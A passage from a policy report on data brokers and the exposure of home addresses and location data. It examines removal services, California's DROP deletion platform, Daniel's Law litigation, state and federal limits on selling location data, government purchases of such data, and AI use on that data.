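Together the services removed 117 of 332 profiles, or 35%. The cheapest service was among the best, so price was a poor guide to quality. With four people per service, small differences between services mean little, though the gap between the top two and the bottom two is probably real.

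The services might have done better if the testers had given them more than a name, current address and date of birth, and had answered their follow-up questions. On the other hand, the testers never rechecked a profile once it had gone, so they could have missed some that came back. In a forum thread, *Consumer Reports: Evaluating People-Search Site Removal Services*, one tester said this was because of limited time and budget, and that profiles do come back but had mostly stayed down over periods as short as the test.

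The test also excluded some of the people in most danger. Volunteers had to have lived at their address for at least two years, so a woman who had just fled an abusive partner would not have qualified. She would need to know whether her new address would appear at all, which the test didn't examine.

Even a 70% removal rate gives little protection against someone looking for one address. The volunteers had about 12 profiles each, and everyone who used a service still appeared on at least one site after four months. If each of 12 profiles had an independent 70% chance of removal, all 12 would be removed only 1.4% of the time. A 50% chance of removing all 12 would require a removal rate of about 94%. The real odds may be somewhat better, because some sites copy from others and one request can remove several profiles.

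California's privacy law did not visibly increase removals. It already required brokers to respond to opt-outs, yet the sites removed 36% of the Californians' profiles, compared with 43% of the profiles of the New Yorkers, who had no such law.

A removal request can disclose personal data. Some sites require a driver's licence number or a current phone number before they remove a record, so a careless request from someone in hiding could give a broker information it lacked. Removal services need to know the address they are meant to hide, and Consumer Reports found that the privacy policies of DeleteMe, IDX and Optery allowed customers' data to pass to a buyer if the company was sold.

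### California's single request

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents ask every registered data broker at once to delete their data, through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which has been available since January 2026. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, explains that the platform turns identifiers such as a person's name, email address and phone number into scrambled codes, a technique called hashing. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download these codes, scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches. When a broker finds a match, it must delete all the data it holds on that person, apart from exempt data, on a rolling 45-day cycle. It must also delete any of this data that it collects again.

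An ordinary opt-out request can give a person's address to a broker that had no record of them. Hashing the address prevents this.

The exemption for public records also applies to DROP, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). It can cover an address from a property filing, which makes it the biggest gap for anyone worried about an attack at home. DROP should work better against location histories and marketing profiles. But a location file may identify people only by advertising ID, and DROP users don't have to enter theirs. A broker with such a file can't match a request that contains only a name and an email address.

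*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 Californians, about 1.5% of the state's population, were using DROP by late November. This followed a $7.9 million outreach contract described in Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. In October, CalPrivacy said that at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of users, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70%. By late November, users had averaged more than 200 deletions each, and few people would have sent that many requests separately.

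These figures come from the brokers, the companies that the law regulates. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a blog series from a company with a privacy app, points out that brokers enter the code "Record deleted" themselves. The code doesn't show whether a broker held one field or a full profile, and the broker may have kept exempt data and backup copies. Independent audits of brokers start in 2028, and California formally proposed rules for the audits in November 2026. The deletion count will remain unverified until someone compares a sample of the codes with the data that brokers still hold.

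About 30% of brokers were processing requests in the first week of August, according to an agency figure reported by Clym, a compliance vendor. The rest may not have been breaking the law, because brokers can wait up to 45 days between downloads.

A data broker that fails to process deletion requests owes $200 per day for each consumer, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, so one that ignored 600,000 people for a single day could in theory owe $120 million. Actual penalties have been much smaller. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists six Delete Act orders between June and August 2026. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 over late registration, which equals 182 days at $200 a day. An Iowa broker settled claims that it had failed to register and had demanded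 unnecessary information from people opting out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*.

Registration matters because an unregistered broker never receives the deletion requests. But neither case shows how the regulator will treat a registered broker that receives requests and doesn't delete anything.

Until January 2027, ordinary businesses can refuse to delete information they got from someone other than the consumer. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that a new law ends this exception and lets businesses keep a suppression list, so that deleted data doesn't return when they next buy data.

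### An audit of the brokers' own request forms

DROP only lets Californians ask brokers to delete their data and stop selling it. For anything else, people still depend on each broker's own forms. Gueorguieva and colleagues audited these forms in the study that counted 522 registered brokers.

They first read the privacy policies of all 522 in June 2025. They read them again at least 45 days after 1 July, the deadline for publishing figures on the privacy requests received. Only 9% published everything the law required, and 45% published no figures.

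Gueorguieva and colleagues then examined the request forms of 250 brokers. They chose 50 that had published no figures, then ranked the others by number of requests and chose 50 from each quarter. They weighted the results to represent all 522 brokers.

| Problem | Share of brokers |
|---|---|
| No way to exercise all six privacy rights | 43% |
| Repeated forms asking for the same information | 43% |
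| Identity checks where the law forbids them | 37% |
| Too much text to search or scroll through | 30% |
| A puzzle to prove the user is human | 21% |
| Demands for sensitive or hard-to-find details | 20% |
| Broken links or contact details | 10% |
| No privacy policy | 3% |

72% of brokers violated the law in at least one way, and 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder. About 12% offered no way to request deletion. One opt-out form required solving eight puzzles in a row. Brokers that received few requests were much more likely to leave out some of the rights, which suggests that little-known firms are the hardest to deal with.

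Gueorguieva and colleagues blame the design of the law more than individual companies. California lets each broker build its own forms and publish its own figures, so monitoring 522 of them takes a lot of manual work. Brokers face no fine for failing to publish the figures. Consumers generally can't sue because legislators dropped that right in a 2018 compromise with the technology industry. The regulator has limited staff and money, and some rules are confusing. The researchers recommend standard forms, machine-readable reports and a right to sue.

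The 9% figure is strict, since a broker failed if it left out any one type of request. The results on forms are more important here, but they don't show whether data disappeared after someone used a form. Brokers that published figures said they had fulfilled more than 80% of deletion requests, a much better rate than Consumer Reports found by checking the sites, though the two sets of results cover different companies and years. The brokers' figures are also unreliable. When Gueorguieva and colleagues compared them with a later version of the state register, only 27 of 457 brokers had identical numbers in both.

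Identity checks have some value when someone asks to see a file, because that person may be an impostor. They are much less useful when someone asks a company to stop selling data, and California forbids them for those requests.

### Laws for judges, police and legislators

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after the attack on Judge Salas's family. It covers judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families. A protected person can send a company a notice to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number. The company must comply within ten business days or pay at least $1,000 per violation, according to Wildstein (2026) in *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel’s Law imposes liability without proof of fault*.

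Officers can also transfer their claims to someone else. Nearly 20,000 transferred theirs to a company called Atlas Data Privacy, which could then send notices and sue on their behalf, according to *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE. A broker that ignored one notice for each of them would owe at least $20 million. That gives brokers a far stronger incentive to comply than California's fines to date, and it doesn't depend on a regulator's budget.

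The federal Daniel Anderl Act of 2022 bars data brokers from knowingly trading in the home addresses and certain other details of current and retired federal judges and their families. It also lets judges demand that websites remove these details. It makes an exception for news stories and other speech on matters of public concern.

State laws vary widely in which officials they protect. EPIC's *Data Broker Harms to Public Officials*, a fact sheet from a privacy group, lists twelve states that protect some officials. Florida's law includes firefighters and public defenders, while New York's covers only judges and their families. Of the laws listed, only Hawaii's names legislators, and it also covers election workers. Minnesota's covers judges and court staff, so it would not have covered Melissa Hortman, a state legislator. Minnesota legislators can request deletion under the state's general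 privacy law, but that law also exempts public records. IAPP reported in 2025 that the law's main author, Steve Elkins, planned to test it on a long list of brokers.

Most US states run address confidentiality programmes for victims of domestic violence, stalking and similar crimes. A participant receives a substitute address, often a post office box, and the programme forwards her mail. State and local agencies must generally accept the substitute, so her real address stays out of new public records. For someone who has just moved, this is better than deletion because brokers can't copy her new address from those records. The programme does not erase records from before she joined, and private companies usually don't have to accept the substitute. If she gives a shop her real address for a delivery, it may still reach a broker.

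### The fight over Daniel's Law

The companies that Atlas sued argue that Daniel's Law violates the First Amendment. A federal district judge let the cases proceed, and the companies appealed to the Third Circuit. In September 2025, that court called the constitutional question "difficult" and asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what state of mind makes a company liable (Bibas, 2025, *Petition and Order to Certify Questions of State Law*).

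The state court answered on 12 August 2026 that a company is liable for actual damages even if it was not careless. Atlas and the state attorney general had wanted the court to borrow standards from older privacy law, perhaps because liability without fault is harder to defend. First Amendment experts said the answer had probably doomed the law, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*.

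The case is now back in the Third Circuit, which in September refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits during the appeal (Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*). It had not decided the appeal when the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version of the law on 27 October. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure*, notes that West Virginia let officials sue a company without first telling it to remove anything. New Jersey requires notice before a lawsuit, so its law could survive even if the Third Circuit accepts the Fourth Circuit's reasoning.

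### The free-speech objection

An address in a property register is true information that the government itself published. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a state can rarely punish someone for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance. Daniel's Law restricts speech based on its subject, and courts usually uphold such laws only if they are the narrowest way to achieve a vital aim. The government's own records may still reveal an address that the law bars others from publishing, in which case the law restricts their speech without keeping the address private.

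Where an official lives can also be news. A legislator may live outside the district, or a tax assessor may have undervalued his own house. In 2023 a local journalist, Charles Kratovil, used public records to show that New Brunswick's police director lived about two hours' drive from the city. The director invoked Daniel's Law to stop him from publishing the address. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against Kratovil in 2025, reasoning that he could name the town without giving the street address. But readers who doubt the story can check it far more easily with an address than with only the name of a town. Police officers and judges also have more power over other people than almost anyone else, so a law that lets them remove facts about themselves deserves suspicion.

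Liability without fault makes these problems worse. A small publisher owes at least $1,000 if it misreads a notice or misses one copy of an address, so it may delete anything doubtful to be safe. Press coverage on the website of the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes some demands as impossible to meet, such as removing hundreds of records by Christmas Eve. The coverage quotes a lawyer for companies that Atlas has sued.

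Defenders reply that Daniel's Law is a privacy rule, and that courts have long allowed people to sue over the disclosure of private facts. Atlas Data Privacy (2025) argued in its brief that the *Daily Mail* test should apply to such rules whether or not they single out a subject. The companies concede that the law serves compelling goals. The law applies only after a request and leaves everyone free to criticise a judge's rulings or report a police officer's misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal court upheld the law even against a company that raises money for Democratic campaigns.

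The objection is convincing for reporters but much less so for companies that sell addresses in bulk, because a broker that sells 5,000 addresses isn't telling the public anything about those people. Daniel's Law treats reporters and brokers alike. A law with a notice period, a fault requirement and a news exception like the one in the federal Act would lose little protection against brokers and be easier to defend. Courts would still have to decide what counts as news, and attackers could still use addresses published in news reports.

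### Who is left out

Officials have a good claim to early protection, because their work makes enemies and attacks on them can intimidate a whole court or legislature. But they often have other protection, and stopping brokers from selling an address may do more for a private person in hiding. New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets a retired police officer demand that a company stop disclosing an address taken from a public record, but it doesn't cover a nurse with a stalker.

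Protecting officials first may also weaken the pressure for wider rules, since legislators who have hidden their own addresses have one less reason to care about everyone else's. But it could also help wider rules pass, because a narrow law can show that brokers are able to comply, and judges who have been threatened may persuade legislators to go further. EPIC favours limits on the amount of data that brokers collect and sell, partly because these would protect the officials whom current laws leave out.

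### What an attacker could still find

Deleting a home address from one source makes it harder to find only to the extent that the next easiest source is harder to use. Many other sources remain, including public registers, old news stories and campaign filings. A relative's profile may also reveal where someone lives after she has deleted her own. New Jersey's law covers immediate family, but a DROP request covers only the person who makes it, and a brother in Nevada can't make one.

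Deleting a broker's record doesn't remove stolen copies or copies the broker has already sold. But a buyer that is itself a registered broker will receive the same DROP request.

An attacker willing to target any member of a group can choose another victim if one person's record is missing. Suppose a broker sells a list of 1,000 members of a religious minority, and 400 of them have the broker delete their records. Those 400 are safer from anyone who uses the list, but an attacker who wants ten victims still has 600 names to choose from. Deletion may then move the danger to people who have never heard of the right to delete, or who live in a state without that right. Deletion helps more when the attacker wants one particular person, but only if no other source still has that person's address.

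## Restricting the collection, sale and purchase of data

A deletion request can only remove data that a company has already collected. Other rules apply earlier, to the phone that produces the data, the ad auction that sends it out, the broker that sells it, or the customer that buys it. Most of the evidence about these rules concerns location data, which often passes through all of these stages. Home addresses mostly come from public records, so phone settings can't hide them.

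### Phone settings

A phone's owner can turn off its advertising ID and deny apps access to its location. Turning off the ID makes it harder for a data broker to tell that scattered location points came from the same phone, and denying location access leaves apps with no coordinates to send. Neither setting hides the phone's IP address.

The US military has been slow to use these settings. Two federal security agencies had for years recommended disabling the advertising ID, according to *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers*, a press release from Sen. Ron Wyden's office. But when Central Command disclosed in April 2026 that adversaries were exploiting location data, the ID was still active on Pentagon phones, and the Pentagon was only testing a way to turn it off. That spring, Central Command gained the ability to switch off location sharing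 on the phones it manages, ten years after a contractor had shown special operations officers the danger.

An armed force can change settings only on phones it manages. A sailor's own phone, or a spouse's, can reveal the same home and drive to the base. The military's suppliers also collect data. Master and colleagues, who audited trackers on Army networks, couldn't tell whether the Pentagon had knowingly let Adobe and Microsoft track its staff or the companies' software did so by default. They recommend setting browsers to block trackers and writing contracts that limit what suppliers collect and bar them from passing it on. They expect these changes to cost very little.

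Most civilians never change their settings, so the default setting matters more than the option to change it. Since April 2021, Apple has made iPhone apps ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps, and apps without permission can't read the advertising ID. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. Apple blocked the ID, but the apps contained about as many tracking components as before, and a few computed a substitute identifier from other details of the phone.

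Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel and colleagues, in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), compared complaints about financial fraud across US postcodes before and after Apple's change. Where the share of iPhone users was 10% higher, complaints fell by about 3%. This is rare evidence that restricting data collection on phones can reduce a crime. But fraudsters will cheat anyone whose details they can get, so the result is more relevant to attackers who would accept any member of a group than to someone looking for a particular judge.

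### Limits on ad auctions

An ad auction could run on much less data. The exchange could drop the advertising ID, shorten the IP address and round the coordinates to the nearest town. Advertisers would still know that someone in Leeds was reading a recipe, but they would find it harder to recognise that person the next day or to check whether the advert led to a sale, so they would probably bid less. Exchanges therefore have little reason to make these changes voluntarily.

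In 2025, Google settled a class action over its ad auctions by agreeing to offer account holders an optional setting that reduces the identifying details it sends to bidders. The setting could help people who know about it and turn it on, but it doesn't affect auctions run by other companies.

In January 2025 EPIC and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the FTC to investigate Google for sending Americans' sensitive data to companies in China and other hostile countries through its ad auctions. They relied on a 2024 law that bars data brokers from supplying such data to foreign adversaries. Their case depends largely on whether Google counts as a data broker under that law. Google can argue that it sells advertising space, not data, but its critics can answer that the bidders still receive the data.

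Rules on what bidders may keep are hard to enforce. The FTC's order bars Mobilewalla from collecting auction data except to take part in the auction, but the exchanges' own rules had already forbidden it to keep data from auctions it lost. An exchange can't see whether a losing bidder keeps the data. Removing the coordinates before the auction avoids this problem because bidders never receive them.

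### Orders and bans on sellers

The United States has no general privacy law, so the FTC has mostly acted against location brokers under its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It announced settlements with X-Mode and InMarket in January 2024, and with Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla that December. Several of these orders restrict data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship, shelters and military sites. The Mobilewalla order also covers data that reveals where someone lives. The Gravy Analytics order has an exception for national security and law enforcement.

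Removing sensitive places from location data makes it harder to choose targets, because a buyer can no longer look up which phones were inside a mosque or on a military base. It does less to stop a buyer who already knows which phone to follow, because the remaining data may still show where to find its owner, such as at a gym every Tuesday evening.

Each order binds only the company that signed it, and many other brokers collect precise location data. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, so other brokers risk little by continuing until the agency acts against them. A US broker was still giving out free samples of Belgian location data in 2025, after the FTC had reached all four settlements.

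State bans on selling data apply to every seller at once. Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data, including precise location, from October 2025, and Oregon banned the sale of precise location from January 2026. These bans apply even if the user consents. Under most other state privacy laws, a company can sell such data with the user's consent, which brokers routinely claim to have because the user tapped a pop-up in an app.

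Both states define precise location as data that places someone within 1,750 feet. A circle of that radius covers about 0.9 square kilometres and would contain about 4,500 residents in a city district with 5,000 people per square kilometre. Brokers may still sell coarser data, which would rarely be enough to identify a particular home there, although in open country the same circle might contain a single farmhouse.

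The two bans are new, and nobody has published a measurement of their effect on the data for sale. A broker whose file contains only advertising IDs has to work out which phones belong to Maryland residents, and it may guess wrong or not try. Other states have narrower rules. Washington restricts private companies from setting up virtual boundaries around health care facilities, and California restricts the collection and sharing of location data related to abortion services (Lopez, 2026, *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*).

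### Fines for phone carriers

The largest US penalties over location data went to phone companies. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, fined the main carriers almost $200 million in total. According to The Record, AT&T was fined more than $57 million, Verizon nearly $47 million, and T-Mobile and its subsidiary Sprint $92 million. The FCC said the carriers had shared customers' locations without consent and failed to protect the data, which passed through intermediaries to outsiders. In 2019 Cox paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a phone through this trade. The carriers wound down the trade that year under public pressure, five years before the fines.

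The Supreme Court ruled against AT&T and Verizon by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026, rejecting their argument that the FCC couldn't fine them without a jury trial. But the Court's reasons weaken the fines. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FCC can't collect a penalty itself. If a company refuses to pay, the agency has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which may then sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reported that the carriers don't have to pay immediately.

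A carrier that disputes an FCC fine can wait to see whether the Justice Department sues to collect it. The FCC's privacy rules cover only what a carrier knows about its customers, so a weather app on a customer's phone can pass equally precise coordinates to an advertising company without breaking them.

### European data protection law

Europe has the broadest rules. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to have a legal basis, in practice usually consent, to collect and share personal data. It covers buyers as well as sellers, treats an advertising ID as personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Even so, journalists obtained billions of location records from phones in Europe as free samples.

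Consent passes down a long chain of companies. A user taps "accept" once, the app passes the data to dozens of partners, and each relies on the previous company's assurance that the user agreed. France's data protection regulator fined the advertising company Criteo €40 million in 2023, partly for failing to check that people had consented.

Regulators also find it easier to act against an app or an advertising company with a European office than against a broker abroad. Norway fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data, including GPS locations, with advertisers. An Oslo court upheld the fine in 2024. Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into Google's ad auctions in May 2019 and had not issued a decision six years later.

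The samples prove that the GDPR has not stopped the trade, but it's impossible to tell from them how much larger the trade would be without the law. Weak enforcement explains the trade's survival better than weak wording does, since a broker that gives strangers two months of people's movements would struggle to justify doing so under any reading of the GDPR. Copying European law into American law would therefore achieve little unless regulators also had the staff and legal reach to enforce it.

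### Sales to foreign adversaries

Two recent American measures restrict who can buy personal data. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA) of 2024 applies to data brokers, and a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 applies to Americans and American companies generally.

| | PADFAA | Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | FTC | Justice Department |
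| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four, plus Cuba and Venezuela |
| Smallest amount covered | Any | Precise location of more than 1,000 devices; health or financial data on more than 10,000 people; ordinary identifiers of more than 100,000 people |
| Data about US government staff and listed sites | No separate category, but military status counts as sensitive | Any amount |
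| Foreign ownership that triggers the ban | 20% | 50% |
| Sales to buyers in other countries | No special duty | The contract must forbid resale to the listed countries |

PADFAA closes some of the gaps that the thresholds leave. A hostile government might want the names and addresses of 5,000 members of an exiled minority in the United States. That is far below the Justice Department's threshold of 100,000 for ordinary identifiers, but PADFAA covers data revealing ethnicity or religion in any amount. The threshold for location data is 1,000 phones, which makes sense for preventing mass espionage but is much too high to protect dissidents from a campaign of murder.

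The purchases by Sherman and colleagues at Duke show how the Justice Department's rule might work. If a Chinese company ordered the same lists of active-duty personnel today, the rule would ban the sale, however few people the lists covered, because the seller marketed the data as being about the military. The team used a website hosted in Singapore as its cover, and Singapore is not one of the countries the rule lists. A broker could still sell to such a buyer if the contract forbade resale to China and the other listed countries, and the broker would have to report any breach it learned of.

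A data seller may never learn that a buyer has broken its contract. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long planted decoy names in them, so that a letter to a decoy exposes unauthorised copying. Decoys won't expose an intelligence service that uses a list only to find people, because it won't write to anybody on the list. A front company in a third country can also sign a contract that it intends to break.

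Enforcement has barely begun. The FTC had brought no public case under PADFAA by July 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement*. On 9 February 2026, the agency sent warning letters to 13 brokers. Biometric Update's *FTC issues warning letters on transfers of sensitive US personal data* reports that some brokers appeared to have offered products revealing people's military status. A warning costs a broker nothing if it changes its practices, but each later violation could cost it more than $50,000.

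Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA)* argues that Congress should fix five drafting flaws in the law before anyone enforces it. One is that a broker can break the law without knowing who controls its customer. If the law covered only knowing sales, however, brokers would be safest asking no questions, and most of the sellers in the Duke study already asked very few. Still, it does seem harsh to punish a company that an intelligence service has skilfully deceived. The Justice Department's rule takes a sensible middle course by covering sellers who knew or should have known who controlled the customer.

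Both measures were in force when Central Command received its reports that adversaries were exploiting location data in the Middle East, but a US broker did not necessarily break either of them. Apps on a phone in the Gulf can send its location to advertising companies in many countries, which can sell it without involving an American seller. A rule on American exports can't stop those sales, but turning off location sharing on the phone stops all of these companies from receiving the data.

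### Purchases by the US government

American agencies buy large amounts of this data, and the law treats buying data differently from demanding it. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history. According to Just Security, agencies have since argued that the warrant requirement applies only when they compel a company to produce records, not when they buy them.

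On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court extended that protection to short periods. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had asked Google which phones were nearby. Google searched more than 500 million accounts, found 19 within 150 metres of the robbery during the hour in question, and eventually named three users, two of whom apparently had nothing to do with the crime. Lopez notes that the police got a warrant only because Google insisted on one.

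The court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a phone user "is not to be viewed as sharing private information with third parties" by using the phone normally (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

The ruling did not address purchases of data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that its logic should cover them, because people whose prayer app sells their location data have shared it even less willingly than Google's users did. On this view, a protection that applies when police demand records should also apply when they buy them. The immigration agency ICE has argued that the Constitution doesn't protect data tied to an advertising ID rather than a phone number. That argument is weak, because investigators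 can easily trace such data to its owner.

Courts may take years to settle the question. Agencies rarely reveal that they bought data, so few defendants can challenge the purchase. Chatrie's case reached the Supreme Court about seven years after the robbery. Lopez adds that judges usually consider these searches when a defendant who looks guilty is trying to exclude evidence, which makes them reluctant to find a search unreasonable. She thinks the ruling could be the high point of digital privacy unless legislatures act.

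Supporters of government purchases can fairly ask why the FBI should need a warrant for a file that an advertiser, or a foreign spy with a front company, can buy. The best answer is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, deport them and kill them abroad. But a warrant rule would restrain only the government, and stalkers and hostile states could still buy the same file.

In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up. The act's current version is part of Senate Bill 4082, according to Lopez. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would also ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers, according to a summary from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office.

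The ban's prospects depend partly on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, though collection continues under a certification that a court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Intelligence chiefs want Congress to restore the power, so privacy advocates can demand a ban on purchases in return.

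That chance may disappear if supporters of Section 702 attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds favours this plan. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, said any renewal next year would be "a very different 702". Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

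### AI and data the government has bought

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight AI companies to use their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security. If it is lawful to buy location data without a warrant, it is presumably also lawful to have a model search that data for everyone who attended a protest. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore gives people no more protection than the law on data purchases does.

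The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and tells them to respect laws protecting Americans' privacy. It doesn't mention purchased data or explain how commanders should check compliance. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, which Just Security considered an important step but one that left agencies too much discretion. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the new privacy language as lip service.

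The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can stop them from using an AI system their missions depend on. That makes it harder for an AI company to enforce its own ban on surveillance. The government argues that soldiers can't rely on a tool its maker might switch off in wartime. That concern is reasonable for weapons and logistics, but it's less convincing as a reason to let an agency analyse Americans' movements without a judge's approval.

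Officials had 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. They had not yet issued it when Just Security reviewed the rules. Intelligence agencies have had a separate framework for purchased data since 2024, but each agency decides for itself whether a dataset is sensitive. The framework does not list location tracking as sensitive, although the Supreme Court has twice held that the government must justify such tracking under the Fourth Amendment.

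### Federal privacy bills

Congress is also considering the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would create a national privacy standard for companies. At a House hearing in June 2026, supporters argued that 22 state privacy laws made compliance difficult, while critics said the bill would weaken the stronger ones, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes the bill because it would prevent states from having stronger protections. A weak national law could therefore override Maryland's and Oregon's bans on selling precise location data, which could leave people at risk of attack less protected than they would be with no national law.

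A children's online safety bill that would create a national registry of data brokers has got further. It passed the House in June, but the Senate had not taken it up by September, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). The registry would show regulators and the public which companies are data brokers, but it would not restrict any sales. California's deletion platform depends on such a list.

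PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026) reports that Congress is also considering rewriting financial privacy law to give consumers stronger rights over their data. This could matter for home addresses, because people give lenders their current address and credit bureaus pass such details on to other companies. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many data brokers like credit bureaus, which may sell reports only for approved purposes, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

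### The case against restriction

A ban on all trade in personal data would slow down identity checks, credit checks and investigations, and would help some criminals. Banks use brokers' records to verify loan applicants' identities, and lenders and landlords use them to check whether people pay their debts. Investigators use them to look for witnesses, missing heirs and parents who owe child support. The police have solved burglaries with purchased location data.

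Fraud prevention and policing don't require brokers to sell to anyone who can pay. US law has long limited credit reports to purposes such as lending and insurance, and it put similar limits on driver records after the murder of Rebecca Schaeffer. A bank can check whether an applicant's address matches without a list of 5,000 service members and their children's ages. To check whether a customer's phone is near the card being used, it can ask for the phone's location through its own app. Police who need personal data can ask a judge for a warrant.

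Narrower rules therefore resolve most of the objection in principle, but approved users can leak data. Criminals have already bought details that people gave when they opened credit cards. Each exception for a legitimate purpose creates accounts that someone can steal, rent out or lie to obtain. Regular audits and a record of every search would reduce that risk but place some burden on honest customers.

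The effect on free services is a more serious difficulty, because adverts pay for them and tracking makes adverts more valuable. Meta, which owns Facebook, estimated that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the European law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. The study found that users lost useful apps, though some of the lost apps were probably of little value.

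A ban on selling precise location would cost much less than the GDPR because it would not affect most advertising. An app can show an advert for a local restaurant without revealing to hundreds of bidders which house the user is in. Some weather and navigation apps would lose income and might start charging users. These costs seem modest, although nobody has measured how much of the apps' income comes from selling coordinates.

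### Stopping collection or checking buyers

Google's handling of location history is the clearest example of stopping collection. Google used to store users' movements on its servers, and it objected to more than 3,000 police warrants for this data on constitutional grounds. By July 2025 it had deleted the data or moved it onto users' phones, according to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. Hackers, bribed employees and foreign governments can't get the data from Google's servers either. The drawback is that Google can't provide the data even when it would help the police find a bank robber such as Chatrie.

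Checking buyers keeps such uses possible, but a buyer refused by one seller can try another. Suppose 20 brokers hold the same file, each turns away 90% of dangerous buyers, and their mistakes are independent. A dangerous buyer who tries all 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting the file from at least one. Each broker would have to turn away about 99.5% of dangerous buyers to reduce that chance to 10%. If only two brokers held the file, the chance would be 19% even if each still turned away only 90%. Limiting the number of companies that hold sensitive data may therefore achieve more than improving each company's checks.

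The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because a buyer who applies to 20 brokers leaves records with all 20. If brokers had to report suspicious requests, as banks report suspicious payments, the police might notice the attempts before the buyer succeeded. That would deter a lone attacker who has to use his own name and bank card, but it would do much less against an intelligence service that can use front companies. Checks on customers also would not have protected the records that hackers took from Gravy Analytics.

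There is a good case for stopping the collection or sale of location data outright, because most people's movements don't need to be in a broker's file. Home addresses are different because governments publish many of them, and courts, lenders and neighbours have ordinary reasons to look them up. A people-search site could still verify its customers, log each search and refuse to sell addresses in bulk. An abuser who has to show identification before searching for his former wife might give up, or might search anyway and leave a record that the police can use.

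## Limits on face databases, scraping, AI services and weapons

Rules for data brokers don't cover the photographs and posts that people put online themselves. Anyone can copy these, and a face search or a language model can connect them to a person. Lawmakers, websites and AI companies have tried to limit these tools directly, and diplomats are discussing rules for the weapons that might use the results.

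### How Clearview AI built its database

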